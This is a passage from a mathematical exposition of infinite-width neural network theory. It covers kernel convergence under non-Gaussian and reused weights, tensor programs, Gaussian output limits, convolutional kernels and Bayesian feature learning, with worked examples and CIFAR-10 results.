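The same change of focus leads to a more general theorem. Let $\phi$ be any measurable function. Suppose that the limiting pre-activation variances are all positive and that $\mathbb E\,\phi(u)^2$ is finite for $u\sim\mathcal N(0,q_+)$, for some $q_+$ larger than all of these variances. Then every $K^l$ converges in probability to $K^l_\infty$ as the smallest hidden width goes to infinity. Close to the limit, the density of each pre-activation is at most a constant times that of $\mathcal N(0,q_+)$. Very large values of $\phi(u)^2$ therefore contribute little to its mean, uniformly over nearby covariances. Cutting off these values and applying Chebyshev's inequality to the rest gives the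 uniform weak law. The density bound also makes $\phi(sg)$ vary continuously with $s$ in mean square, and the Hermite expansion makes $T$ continuous in the correlation, including at $\pm1$. The theorem covers the step function and extends the result for $\exp(cx^2)$ to all limiting variances below $1/(4c)$.

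## Proofs that allow non-Gaussian or reused weights

When the weights are Gaussian and every layer has a new weight matrix, the kernel matrix $K^l$ alone determines the distribution of the next layer, so a proof by induction only needs to track $K^l$. Many networks break one of these conditions. Some are initialised with uniformly distributed weights, and recurrent networks multiply by the same matrix at every time step. The kernel usually still converges to a deterministic limit, but proving this requires tracking more than the kernel.

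### What the kernel no longer determines

Each weight is $W^l_{ij}=\sigma_w\,\omega_{ij}/\sqrt{n_l}$, where the $\omega_{ij}$ are independent with a common distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Given the activations $y^l$, the next channels are still independent, but their distribution now depends on the individual activations. With Gaussian weights, the activations $(1,0,2)$ and $(\sqrt5,0,0)$ give the same distribution because their kernel values are equal. If $\omega_{ij}$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the first vector gives pre-activations of $\pm0.82$ and $\pm2.45$, while the second gives only $\pm1.83$.

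For ReLU with one input and a symmetric weight distribution, we can calculate how much this matters. Let $\mu_4=\mathbb E\,\omega^4$, which is 3 for Gaussian weights, 1.8 for uniform weights and 1 for random signs. Let $k=K^l(x,x)$, and let $Q$ be the average of $y^l_j(x)^4$ over the layer. Then

$$\mathbb E[K^{l+1}\mid y^l]=k,\qquad \operatorname{Var}[K^{l+1}\mid y^l]=\frac1{n_{l+1}}\Big(5k^2+\frac{2(\mu_4-3)\,Q}{n_l}\Big).$$

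In a typical wide layer, $Q$ is about $6k^2$, so random signs lower the variance by about half a per cent when the layer has 1,000 units. But if a single unit dominates the layer, $Q/n_l$ is close to $k^2$ and the correction does not shrink as the layer widens. A proof for general weights therefore has to rule out such layers, which requires controlling higher moments.

In the first layer, the effect of the weight distribution persists as the width grows, because each pre-activation is a sum over only $n_0$ input coordinates. For the toy inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, random-sign weights make both pre-activations $\pm1$, and both are positive a quarter of the time. The off-diagonal entry of $K^1$ therefore converges to 0.25, compared with 0.16 for Gaussian weights. In the second layer, the limits are 0.30 for random signs and 0.25 for Gaussian weights. Hanin notes that the starting covariance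 of the recursion is not universal, although every later step is the same for all weight distributions.

### Exchangeable channels

Random variables are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The units of a hidden layer have this property even when they are dependent, and Matthews and colleagues built their proof on it. They take any fixed linear combination of next-layer pre-activations, over inputs and channels, and leave out the biases. This combination equals

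$$S=\frac1{\sqrt{n_l}}\sum_{j=1}^{n_l}X_j,$$

where $X_j$ comes from unit $j$ of layer $l$. The $X_j$ are exchangeable because they are independent and identically distributed given the activations of layer $l-1$.

Blum, Chernoff, Rosenblatt and Teicher proved a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables in 1958. In the version that Matthews and colleagues adapted from it, the $X_j$ have mean zero, finite third absolute moments and a variance that tends to $\sigma^2$. The sum $S$ then converges in distribution to $\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$ if

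$$\mathbb E[X_1X_2]=0,\qquad \mathbb E[X_1^2X_2^2]\to\sigma^4,\qquad \frac{\mathbb E|X_1|^3}{\sqrt{n_l}}\to0.$$

The first condition holds because different units have independent weights of mean zero. The third prevents a few units from dominating the sum. The second is the kernel's convergence in disguise, as the ReLU network with one input shows. There $X_j=\sqrt2\,\omega_jy^l_j$ for a single output, and given $K^{l-1}$ the squares of two activations are independent with mean $K^{l-1}$. Hence

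$$\mathbb E[X_1^2X_2^2]=4\,\mathbb E\big[(K^{l-1})^2\big]=4k^2(1+r),$$

where $k$ is now $K^0(x,x)$ and $r$ is the relative variance of $K^{l-1}$. Since $\sigma^4=4k^2$, the condition holds exactly when $r\to0$.

Matthews and colleagues verify it without computing any variance. By induction, any fixed number of channels in the layer below converge jointly to independent Gaussians, so products of their activations converge in distribution. The means of these products also converge if higher moments stay bounded. Matthews and colleagues bound the eighth moments layer by layer, using a "linear envelope" condition on the nonlinearity, $|\phi(u)|\le c+m|u|$.

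Two details of the theorem come from the proof technique. The central limit theorem requires infinitely many exchangeable variables, so Matthews and colleagues give each layer infinitely many extra units that feed into nothing. They also require strictly increasing widths, which lets them place the networks in an array with at most one network for each width.

Hanin objects that the exchangeability argument, at least as Matthews and colleagues carry it out, leads to "unnatural restrictions" on nonlinearities and weights. Their theorem does cover only Gaussian weights, and its linear envelope condition excludes $x^2$ and $e^x$, both of which meet the conditions of Novak and colleagues. But these restrictions come from the moment bounds rather than from exchangeability. The three conditions above don't require Gaussian weights, which mainly make the moment bounds easy to prove.

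### Averages whose variance vanishes

Hanin's own proof works with "collective observables". These are averages over a layer of the form

$$O=\frac1{n_{l+1}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{l+1}}f(z^l_i),$$

where $z^l_i$ is the vector of channel $i$'s pre-activations on the $P$ inputs and $f$ grows no faster than a polynomial. Each entry of $K^{l+1}$ is one of them, with $f(u)=\phi(u(x))\,\phi(u(x'))$. Hanin proves that the mean of every collective observable converges and that its variance goes to zero.

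The first stage of the proof assumes Gaussian weights above the first layer. As with the kernel itself, widening the layer removes all of the variance of $O$ except the covariance between two channels, which is the variance of their shared conditional mean:

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(z^l_1),f(z^l_2)\big)=\operatorname{Var}F\big(\mathcal A(K^l)\big),\qquad F(\Sigma)=\mathbb E_{u\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)}f(u).$$

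The entries of $K^l$ are collective observables one layer down. By induction they converge to constants. If $f$ is continuous, then $F$ is too, and $F(\mathcal A(K^l))$ also converges to a constant.

Its variance goes to zero only if its large values are rare enough. Hanin appeals to the continuous mapping theorem here, which gives convergence in distribution but says nothing about the means of unbounded functions. Jensen's inequality closes the gap, since for every $p\ge1$

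$$K^l(x,x)^p\le\frac1{n_l}\sum_{j=1}^{n_l}|y^l_j(x)|^{2p}.$$

The right-hand side is another collective observable, so by the induction hypothesis its mean stays bounded. An induction on the kernel entries alone would not give this bound, which is one reason to prove the result for all such $f$ together.

In the second stage, Hanin uses Lindeberg's method to replace the general weights with Gaussian ones, swapping the weights from one unit of the layer below at a time. Let $g$ be a smooth function of finitely many pre-activations. In a Taylor expansion of $g$, the first- and second-order terms agree on average because the old and new weights have the same mean and variance. The third-order term for each swap is of size $n_l^{-3/2}$, so the total change after $n_l$ swaps is of order $n_l^{-1/2}$, and both kinds of weights give the same limit. The constant grows with the number of channels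 that $g$ involves, but the mean and variance of a collective observable depend on only one or two channels, however wide the layer is.

Hanin proves the limit for weights drawn from any single distribution with mean zero, variance proportional to 1/width, and finite moments of all orders. The nonlinearity must be absolutely continuous, with a derivative that grows no faster than a polynomial. Hanin knew of no earlier article on general weights in deep networks, although the sequential argument of Novak and colleagues had already allowed them.

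Biases are different, because each pre-activation contains only one and nothing averages it out. Suppose that the weighted sum converges to a Gaussian of variance 1 and the bias is $\pm1$ with equal probability. The pre-activation then has a kurtosis of 2.5 in the limit, where a Gaussian has 3. Hanin's two remedies are to make the biases Gaussian or to let their variance shrink to zero as the layers widen. Without either, the outputs are not Gaussian, but the kernel can still become deterministic. Biases in different channels are independent, so averages over a layer still converge to values that depend on the bias distribution.

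### How many moments are enough

Work from 2026 reduces the number of moments that the weights need. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, treats fully connected networks with Gaussian biases and a Lipschitz nonlinearity. For a fixed depth, the output's distance from its Gaussian limit is at most a constant times

$$\Big(\frac1{n_1}+\dots+\frac1{n_L}\Big)^{1/2},$$

with an explicit constant. With one input, the proof needs a finite moment of order $5\cdot2^{L+1}$, which is 80 for three hidden layers. With several inputs it needs twice that order, an invertible covariance matrix at the second layer of pre-activations, and a $\phi'$ whose mean under the limiting Gaussian distribution is non-zero in each layer. Uniform weights and random signs have moments of every order, so for them the moment condition costs nothing.

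Bassetti and De Palma (2026), in *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights*, assume far fewer moments and cover convolutional networks, but they leave out biases and give no convergence rate. For finitely many inputs and a nonlinearity of linear growth, such as ReLU, a finite weight moment of some order above 2 is enough. If $\phi$ grows like $|x|^r$ with $r>1$, the required order is multiplied by $r$ at each layer, going from the last weights back to the first. For $\phi(x)=x^2$ and three hidden layers, the orders must exceed 2, 4, 8 and 16. Convergence over a bounded set of inputs requires moments of order greater than the number of input coordinates, which is 3,072 for $32\times32$ colour images.

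Their induction uses exchangeability again, but through a law of large numbers. Let $Z_{n,1},\dots,Z_{n,n}$ be exchangeable, and suppose that any fixed number of them converge jointly to independent copies of a variable $Z$ as $n\to\infty$. If $\Psi$ is continuous and $\mathbb E|\Psi(Z_{n,1})|^{1+\varepsilon}$ stays bounded for some $\varepsilon>0$, then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Psi(Z_{n,i})\xrightarrow{\;P\;}\mathbb E\,\Psi(Z).$$

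The published proof has a gap. It constructs the $Z_{n,i}$ and their limits on one probability space, where each channel converges separately, and then assumes that the expected error is the same in every channel, which the construction does not guarantee.

The lemma is still true, and Hanin's way of splitting the variance gives a direct proof. If $\Psi$ is bounded, the variance of the average is at most $C/n$, for some constant $C$, plus the covariance of $\Psi(Z_{n,1})$ and $\Psi(Z_{n,2})$. This covariance goes to zero because $(Z_{n,1}, Z_{n,2})$ converges to an independent pair. If $\Psi$ is unbounded, we can truncate it at $\pm M$. By the moment bound, the expected size of the discarded part is at most a constant times $M^{-\varepsilon}$, uniformly in $n$, so we can make it as small as we like by increasing $M$.

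In a network, $Z_{n,i}$ holds the pre-activations of channel $i$. By the lemma, the kernel becomes deterministic, and so does the conditional variance of the next pre-activations. Lyapunov's central limit theorem for independent terms then shows that any fixed number of next-layer channels converge to independent Gaussians, which completes the induction step. Bassetti and De Palma keep exchangeability and avoid both restrictions that Hanin criticised.

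### A recurrent network

Reusing a weight matrix causes a different problem. Consider a recurrent network with $n$ ReLU units, in which an input $x$ sets the first state, $h_1=\phi(Ux)$, and each later state is $h_{t+1}=\phi(Wh_t)$. The entries of $U$ are Gaussian with variance $2/n_0$, and those of $W$ are Gaussian with variance $2/n$. Let $K_{st}=\frac1n h_s^\top h_t$ be the kernel for time steps $s$ and $t$.

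The product $Wh_1$ behaves like an ordinary layer because $h_1$ does not depend on $W$, whereas $h_2$ does. If unit $i$ is active in $h_2$, then row $i$ of $W$ has a positive product with $h_1$ and is likely to have a larger product with $h_2$. Given only $h_2$, the units of $Wh_2$ are generally neither independent nor centred on zero.

Conditioning on the whole history solves this. Split $h_2$ into a multiple of $h_1$ and a remainder $\rho$ orthogonal to it:

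$$h_2=\alpha h_1+\rho,\qquad \alpha=\frac{K_{12}}{K_{11}},\qquad Wh_2=\alpha\,Wh_1+W\rho.$$

The history already determines $\alpha\,Wh_1$. A Gaussian matrix has independent products with orthogonal vectors, so $W\rho$ is fresh noise. Therefore

$$(Wh_2)_i\mid h_1,Wh_1\;\sim\;\mathcal N\Big(\alpha\,(Wh_1)_i,\;2\Big(K_{22}-\frac{K_{12}^2}{K_{11}}\Big)\Big),$$

independently for each unit $i$. The units have different means, but the coefficients depend only on kernel entries. If those entries converge to constants, the formula becomes the usual conditional distribution for a Gaussian pair with covariances $2K_{st}$. In the limit, $Wh_1$ and $Wh_2$ therefore behave as if $W$ were independent of both states.

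With $k=K^0(x,x)$, the limits are $K_{tt}=k$ at every step and $K_{12}=k/\pi\approx0.32k$. So each unit of $Wh_2$ has a conditional mean of 0.32 times its previous pre-activation and a conditional variance of $1.80k$. The ReLU formula then gives $K_{23}\approx0.49k$ and $K_{34}\approx0.60k$. With a new matrix at each step, the limit for successive states would stay at $0.32k$. Reusing the matrix makes neighbouring states more alike without changing the limiting distribution at any single step.

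This split requires Gaussian weights, because no other distribution of independent weights gives independent products for every pair of orthogonal vectors. For networks whose weights are both non-Gaussian and reused, Bassetti and De Palma cite *Non-Gaussian tensor programs*, by Golikov and Yang (2022). The paper allows weights with moments of all orders if the nonlinearity is smooth enough, or sub-Gaussian weights, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, if the nonlinearity is Lipschitz.

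### Tensor programs

Greg Yang's tensor programs apply the same idea to a wide range of architectures. A tensor program is a list of instructions that computes one vector per line. The basic language, Netsor, has two instructions. One multiplies a vector by a random matrix, and the other applies a function coordinate by coordinate to one or more vectors of equal length. Loops have to be written out, so the recurrent network becomes

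$$g_1=Ux,\quad h_1=\phi(g_1),\quad g_2=Wh_1,\quad h_2=\phi(g_2),\quad g_3=Wh_2,\ \dots$$

A matrix may appear in any number of lines, such as when a network processes several inputs or a convolutional filter slides over many pixels. Reuse is simpler in these two cases because none of the vectors that the matrix multiplies depend on it.

Yang's master theorem is roughly that, as the widths grow, the coordinates of the program's vectors come to resemble independent draws from one joint distribution, so averages over coordinates converge to expectations. The basic language excludes transposes because $W^\top$ can't be treated as independent of $W$. If $W$ is an $n \times n$ Gaussian matrix with entries of variance $1/n$ and $h$ is a fixed vector, the mean of $W^\top Wh$ is $h$, but it would be zero if $W^\top$ were a separate random matrix. Backpropagation multiplies by transposes, so it needs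 a richer language.

The master theorem gives no rate of convergence. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, supply one for Gaussian weights and Lipschitz nonlinearities. Their Corollary 1.3 is a law of large numbers for kernels. For any two vectors $h$ and $h'$ of length $n$ in a program, and any $p\ge1$,

$$\Big(\mathbb E\,\Big|\frac1n h^\top h'-K_\infty(h,h')\Big|^p\Big)^{1/p}\le c\sum_m\frac1{\sqrt m},$$

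where $K_\infty(h,h')$ is the deterministic limit and $m$ runs over the hidden widths. (For a kernel of the output layer, the sum includes the output dimension.) The constant $c$ depends on $p$, the program and its inputs, but not on the widths. By Markov's inequality, every kernel entry converges in probability when the smallest hidden width goes to infinity. In the recurrent network the error is at most $c/\sqrt n$ for any fixed number of steps.

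The exact ReLU variance shows that the bound's order, $1/\sqrt n$, is the best possible, since the error with one hidden layer, one input and $p=2$ is exactly $\sqrt5\,k/\sqrt n$. With three layers of 1,000 units, the exact error is $0.12k$, but the bound with $c=\sqrt5\,k$ gives $0.21k$ because it adds the layers' errors, whereas to first order their variances add. Agazzi and colleagues do not calculate $c$, so we cannot use the corollary to work out how wide a particular network has to be.

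At first sight the proof looks circular. The corollary follows from a theorem that the vectors in a finite program are close to their infinite-width versions, and the proof of that theorem uses the corollary. Agazzi and colleagues avoid circularity by going through the program one line at a time. Here is the step from $h_2$ to $h_3$ in the recurrent network:

1. Suppose that $h_1$ and $h_2$ differ from their infinite-width versions by order $1/\sqrt n$ per coordinate, in root mean square. Then $K_{12}$ is equally close to the same average computed from the infinite-width versions.
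2. That average has $n$ independent terms, so it is within order $1/\sqrt n$ of its mean. This proves the corollary for the lines computed so far.
3. The coefficient $\alpha$ and the conditional variance in $g_3=Wh_2$ are therefore accurate to order $1/\sqrt n$. Using the same Gaussian noise for both versions of $g_3$ keeps the two versions close.
4. Because $\phi$ is Lipschitz, it magnifies the remaining difference by at most a constant factor, so $h_3$ is close to its infinite-width version as well.

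Here $\phi$ itself must be Lipschitz, whereas the proof by Novak and colleagues requires only the covariance map to be Lipschitz. ReLU and tanh are Lipschitz, but $x^2$, $e^x$ and the step function are not.

Step 3 could also fail if the matrix has already multiplied several vectors, because the coefficients then involve the inverse of those vectors' kernel matrix, which may be singular in the limit. The limiting kernel matrix is singular when one limiting vector is a linear combination of earlier ones. Agazzi and colleagues show that the same linear relation holds at finite width, so they can replace the multiplication with a combination of products the program has already computed. They also extend the result to programs that use kernel entries as numbers in later lines, as attention layers do.

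| Proof | Weights | Nonlinearity $\phi$ | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthews and colleagues: exchangeable central limit theorem | Gaussian | Continuous, at most linear growth | Outputs in distribution, strictly increasing widths |
| Hanin: vanishing variance, then swapping weights | General, all moments finite | Absolutely continuous, $\phi'$ of polynomial growth | Kernel in probability and outputs in distribution, all widths to infinity |
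| Celli: direct comparison with the Gaussian limit | General, moment of order $5\cdot2^{L+1}$ for one input | Lipschitz | Outputs in distribution, with a rate |
| Bassetti and De Palma: exchangeable law of large numbers | General, order above 2 if $\phi$ grows linearly | Continuous, polynomial growth | Kernel in probability and outputs in distribution, all widths to infinity |
| Agazzi and colleagues: line-by-line induction | Gaussian, reuse allowed | Lipschitz | Kernel in $p$-th mean and outputs in distribution, with a rate |

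## From a fixed covariance to Gaussian outputs

At finite width, the outputs $z^L$ of a network with Gaussian weights follow a Gaussian mixture, with one covariance matrix for each possible value of $K^L$. As the hidden layers widen, $K^L$ concentrates at $K^L_\infty$, so nearly all of these covariances approach $\mathcal A(K^L_\infty)$ and the mixture converges to a single Gaussian.

### The characteristic-function proof

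This is Theorem F.6 of Novak and colleagues. Their proof uses characteristic functions, which are averages of the form $\mathbb E\,e^{\mathrm i S}$ with $\mathrm i=\sqrt{-1}$. Here $S=\sum_j a_j^\top z^L_j$ is a sum over any $m$ outputs, where $z^L_j$ lists the values of output $j$ on all $P$ inputs and $a_j$ is any vector with one entry per input.

1. Hold $K^L$ fixed. The outputs are then independent Gaussian vectors with covariance $\mathcal A(K^L)$, so $S$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $V=\sum_j a_j^\top\mathcal A(K^L)\,a_j$.
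2. A centred Gaussian $S$ of variance $v$ has $\mathbb E\,e^{\mathrm iS}=e^{-v/2}$. Averaging over $K^L$ gives an identity that is exact at every width:
$$\mathbb E\,e^{\mathrm iS}=\mathbb E\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^m a_j^\top\mathcal A(K^L)\,a_j\Big).$$
3. The exponential on the right is a continuous function of $K^L$ with values between 0 and 1. Since $K^L\to K^L_\infty$ in probability, its mean converges to its value at $K^L_\infty$.
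4. That value is the characteristic function of $m$ independent Gaussian vectors with covariance $\mathcal A(K^L_\infty)$. By Lévy's continuity theorem, convergence of characteristic functions for every choice of the $a_j$ is the same as convergence in distribution.

For step 3, Novak and colleagues cite Lipschitz continuity near $K^L_\infty$, but continuity is enough. The proof also relies on the exponential being bounded, which limits the influence of rare draws in which $K^L$ is far from its limit. For example, with $\phi(x)=e^x$ and two hidden layers, the output has infinite variance at every finite width but still converges to a Gaussian.

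Different outputs become independent because the limit factorises. The exponential of a sum over outputs is a product with one factor per output, and if $K^L$ is constant, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. At finite width it does not. For two outputs of a ReLU network on one input, the gap is

$$\mathbb E\,e^{\mathrm i(t_1z_1+t_2z_2)}-\mathbb E\,e^{\mathrm it_1z_1}\,\mathbb E\,e^{\mathrm it_2z_2}=\operatorname{Cov}\big(e^{-t_1^2K^L},\,e^{-t_2^2K^L}\big),$$

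which is never negative, since both exponentials fall as $K^L$ rises.

The number of outputs has to stay fixed as the width grows. For a network with one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU units and $m$ outputs, the relative variance of the average squared output is, to leading order, $2/m$ from the outputs' own randomness plus $5/n$ from the kernel they share. With 100 hidden units, the two parts are equal at 40 outputs. If $m$ grows in proportion to $n$, the shared part remains a fixed fraction of the total at every width, even though any two outputs become independent.

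A deterministic kernel is also necessary for a Gaussian output. Pleiss and Cunningham (2021), in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, prove this at finite width. By Jensen's inequality,

$$\mathbb E\,e^{-V/2}\ge e^{-\mathbb E V/2},$$

with equality only if $V$ is constant, and the right-hand side is what a Gaussian with the same covariance would give. A finite network is therefore a Gaussian process only if its conditional covariance does not vary between draws. The sign nonlinearity with a single input is one such case, since its kernel is always 1.

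The same holds in the limit. If the outputs converge to a Gaussian, then $\mathbb E\,e^{-sV}\to e^{-sv}$ for some number $v$ and every $s\ge0$, so $V\to v$ in probability. In a fully connected network, the values of $V$ for different vectors $a_j$ determine every entry of $K^L$. With Gaussian weights, the last kernel therefore converges to a constant if and only if the outputs converge to a Gaussian.

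### How far from Gaussian a ReLU output is

For ReLU with one input, the output's kurtosis is $3(1+r)$, as in the bottleneck example, where $r$ is the relative variance of $K^L$. The factor of 3 comes from the fourth moment of a Gaussian, and the factor $1+r$ is the mean of $(K^L)^2$ divided by the squared mean of $K^L$. The excess over the Gaussian value of 3 is therefore $3r$. With one hidden layer of 100 units, $r=5/100$ and the excess is 0.15. With three hidden layers, the excess is 0.47 at 100 units per layer and 0.045 at 1,000.

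An excess kurtosis of 0.15 is hard to see in a histogram. The standard error of the sample kurtosis is about $\sqrt{24/N}$ for $N$ draws of a nearly Gaussian variable, so the excess reaches two standard errors only after about 4,300 networks have been initialised. The effect is larger in the tails, where the output lands more than four standard deviations from zero about once in 6,000 draws, compared with once in 16,000 for a Gaussian.

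The deviation has the same sign in general. Pleiss and Cunningham prove that every even moment from the fourth upwards is at least as large as that of a Gaussian with the same covariance, and that the density at zero is at least as high. The output distributions of random finite-width networks therefore have sharper peaks and heavier tails than their infinite-width limits.

### From finitely many inputs to whole functions

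Theorem F.6 covers any finite set of inputs, and so any dataset, but not quantities that depend on infinitely many inputs at once, such as the largest output over a region. For example, a random function on $[0,1]$ might be zero except for a spike of height 1 and width $1/n$ at a uniformly random position. As $n$ grows, its values at any finite set of points converge to zero in probability, but its maximum is always 1.

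Convergence of whole functions needs a further property, uniform tightness, which rules out such spikes. It requires that, for every $\delta>0$, a single compact set of continuous functions contains the random function with probability at least $1-\delta$ at every width. Bracale, Favaro and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Width Functional Asymptotics for Deep Gaussian Neural Networks*, establish it with the Kolmogorov–Chentsov criterion. If $f_n$ is one output of a network of width $n$, it is enough that the values of $f_n$ at the origin are tight and that

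$$\mathbb E\,|f_n(x)-f_n(x')|^a\le H\,\|x-x'\|^{\,n_0+b}$$

for some positive constants $a$, $b$ and $H$ that do not depend on $n$.

The proof needs $\phi$ to be Lipschitz, with constant $\Lambda$ say. Given the layer below, the difference between a unit's pre-activations on $x$ and $x'$ is Gaussian, with variance at most $\sigma_w^2\Lambda^2$ times the average squared difference one layer down. For any $\theta\ge1$, the $2\theta$-th moment of a Gaussian is a constant $C_\theta$ times the $\theta$-th power of its variance, and by Jensen's inequality the power of an average is at most the average of the powers. Hence

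$$\mathbb E\,|z^l_i(x)-z^l_i(x')|^{2\theta}\le C_\theta\,(\sigma_w\Lambda)^{2\theta}\;\mathbb E\,|z^{l-1}_i(x)-z^{l-1}_i(x')|^{2\theta}.$$

The width no longer appears. In the first layer, the left-hand side is a constant times $\|x-x'\|^{2\theta}$, so the criterion holds whenever $2\theta>n_0$.

The order of the moment must exceed the number of input coordinates, as in Bassetti and De Palma's condition for non-Gaussian weights. Gaussian weights have moments of every order, so the limit holds, but the constant $H$ is extremely large for images.

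Hanin takes a different route to the same kind of limit. He bounds the steepness of the random function on a compact set of inputs, with probability close to one and uniformly in the widths. He then applies the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, which says that bounded functions with a common bound on their steepness lie in a compact set of functions. Convergence of the whole function in distribution implies the same for any continuous functional of it, including its maximum over the set of inputs.

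### Which kernel entries a convolutional network uses

An image classifier's readout turns the activations at $d$ pixels into one number per class. Flattening them into a vector uses only the same-pixel entries of the last kernel, while global average pooling uses all the entries. Novak and colleagues give the limiting covariances as

$$\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{d}\sum_{\alpha}K^L_{\infty,\alpha\alpha}(x,x')\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{d^2}\sum_{\alpha,\alpha'}K^L_{\infty,\alpha\alpha'}(x,x')$$

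for flattening and pooling respectively. After flattening, every pixel has its own independent output weights, so products between different pixels average to zero. Pooling gives all pixels of a channel the same output weight, and those products remain.

A locally connected network has the same layout as a convolutional network but draws separate weights at every position instead of sharing them. Its same-pixel kernel entries follow the same recursion, because that recursion never involves two different pixels of one layer. Without pooling, the two architectures therefore have the same Gaussian process limit.

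A two-pixel example shows the difference. Let $x=(1,0)$ and $x'=(0,1)$, which is the same image shifted by one pixel. The network has one hidden ReLU layer whose filter covers a single pixel, with weight variance 2/width and no biases. The table gives the limiting correlation between the outputs on $x$ and $x'$.

| Readout | Shared weights | Separate weights at each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening | 0 | 0 |
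| Average pooling | 1 | 0.32 |

With flattening, the outputs for the image and its shifted copy are unrelated in both architectures. With pooling and shared weights, the outputs are identical, because the shift only moves the activation to another pixel and the average doesn't depend on its position.

The value 0.32, which is $1/\pi$, contradicts Novak and colleagues' claim that separate weights make every kernel entry for two different pixels zero, so that pooling only rescales the covariance of a locally connected network. The claim holds for odd nonlinearities such as the error function. With ReLU, activations at different pixels are independent but have positive means, and the entry is the product of those means. If all pixels have similar pre-activation variances, these products add nearly the same constant to every covariance, much like a larger bias, so the practical effect may be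 small. In the paper's experiments, trained locally connected networks did perform almost equally well with and without pooling.

At finite width, weight sharing changes how much the kernel fluctuates, even without pooling. Take an image whose pixels are all equal, and a layer with 64 channels and 100 pixels. With separate weights, the flattened readout averages over 6,400 independent activations, and the relative variance of its covariance is $5/6400$, or 0.0008. With shared weights, all pixels of a channel have the same activation, and the relative variance is $5/64$, or 0.08. Aitchison (2020), in *Why bigger is not always better*, found the same pattern in 10,000 random linear networks. For inputs that did not vary across the image, the kernel's variance fell as the image grew if the weights were separate, but stayed constant if they were shared.

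### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Novak and colleagues tested how much of this matters in practice on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They compared networks trained by gradient descent with Gaussian process predictions, which don't require training any weights. These are the test accuracies of the best model of each kind, counting only trained networks that classified every training image correctly.

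| Model | Trained network | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, with pooling | 85.2% | 77.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 75.2% | 67.1% |
| Fully connected | 54.5% | 58.9% |

At the time, 67.1 per cent was the record for Gaussian processes without trainable kernels. The pooled process needed too much computation to run on the full dataset, and the 77.4 per cent is a later addition, calculated with the Neural Tangents software library. That figure comes from a single eight-layer model, whereas the trained networks were tuned through a large search over settings. Tuning may therefore explain part of the gap in the top row.

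The trained convolutional network without pooling reached 75.2 per cent because it used ReLU and a large learning rate. With a small learning rate, the best such network reached 66.7 per cent, slightly below the Gaussian process. When the networks did not have to fit the training images perfectly, these figures rose to 82.4 and 77.1 per cent respectively. The infinite-width limit therefore predicted the accuracy of some trained networks well, but not that of the best ones.

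Novak and colleagues conjecture that the best networks benefit from equivariance, which means that the hidden activations shift when the input shifts. Weight sharing provides this property but has no effect on the limit without pooling. The fully connected results fit the conjecture because the Gaussian process does better than the trained network in that case. Aitchison's alternative explanation is that shared weights leave more variation in the kernel for the data to act on.

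### Why data cannot change a fixed kernel

The theorem concerns networks with random weights. Its most direct extension to learning is Bayesian, treating the random network as a prior and conditioning on training data. In the limit, conditioning cannot change the kernel. Let $B$ be the event that $K^L$ is more than $\varepsilon$ from $K^L_\infty$, and let $E$ be the random network's total squared error on the training set. By Bayes' rule with observation noise of variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$,

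$$\Pr(B\mid\text{data})\le\frac{\Pr(B)}{\mathbb E\,\exp\!\big(-E/2\sigma_\varepsilon^2\big)}.$$

The numerator goes to zero as the widths grow. The denominator is the mean of a bounded continuous function of the outputs, so by Theorem F.6 it converges to a positive number. The ratio therefore goes to zero, so in the limit the kernel is still deterministic after conditioning on the data and has the same value as before. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reaches the corresponding conclusion that the posterior distribution of a hidden unit's weights converges to the prior.

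Pleiss and Cunningham explain that a network in this limit can no longer adapt its kernel to the training data. At finite width, the Bayesian prediction is an average over many kernels, weighted by how well each explains the data. In the limit, only one kernel is left. Aitchison describes what this means for transfer learning, where a network learns a representation on a large dataset and reuses it on a smaller one. An infinitely wide Bayesian network has the same last-layer kernel before and after training on the large dataset, so it has no learned representation to transfer.

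To check whether real networks differ in this respect, Aitchison trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and compared its kernels on test images with those of the infinite network. Before training, the two sets of kernels were highly correlated. After training, the correlation was about 0.5 at the first layer and almost zero at the last, where the trained network's kernel had come to resemble one built from the class labels. Training therefore changed the network's kernel, but the experiment does not show that this change caused its accuracy.

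Pleiss and Cunningham varied the width of networks to see how it affected performance. On six regression datasets of at most 1,000 points, Bayesian networks with one hidden layer usually predicted best with 8 to 16 hidden units and got worse as they widened. Residual networks trained conventionally on CIFAR-10, with a penalty on large weights, did best at widths between 500 and 1,000. On handwritten digits, the decline at large widths mostly disappeared when the penalty was weak.

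The Bayesian experiments fit the argument about fixed kernels more closely than the others do. Pleiss and Cunningham justify the comparison by noting that training with a weight penalty finds the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior. But in Aitchison's analysis of deep linear networks, the most probable weights adapt the kernel to the labels equally at every width, and only typical draws from the posterior stop adapting it as width grows. So a frozen kernel may not be why wide trained networks got worse. Aitchison suggests that the extra flexibility of the most probable weights could lead to overfitting.

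The bound above also requires a fixed dataset. If the number of training examples grows with the network, the denominator can shrink as fast as the numerator. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) studies networks with about as many examples as parameters, where features can adapt to the data. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) attributes feature learning in wide Bayesian networks to large deviations of the posterior.

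### Deterministic kernels that move during training

Gradient descent can also leave the kernel unchanged. With the weight scaling used so far and a suitable learning rate, each weight in a very wide network needs to move only slightly to fit the data. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights, which is the lazy regime. Its outputs remain Gaussian across random initialisations, but with a new mean and covariance. They depend on the neural tangent kernel $\Theta$, the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights on two inputs. At a single training input with target $y$, after training for time $t$ on half the squared error, the output has

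$$\text{mean}\;\big(1-e^{-\Theta t}\big)\,y\qquad\text{and variance}\qquad e^{-2\Theta t}\times\text{the initial variance}.$$

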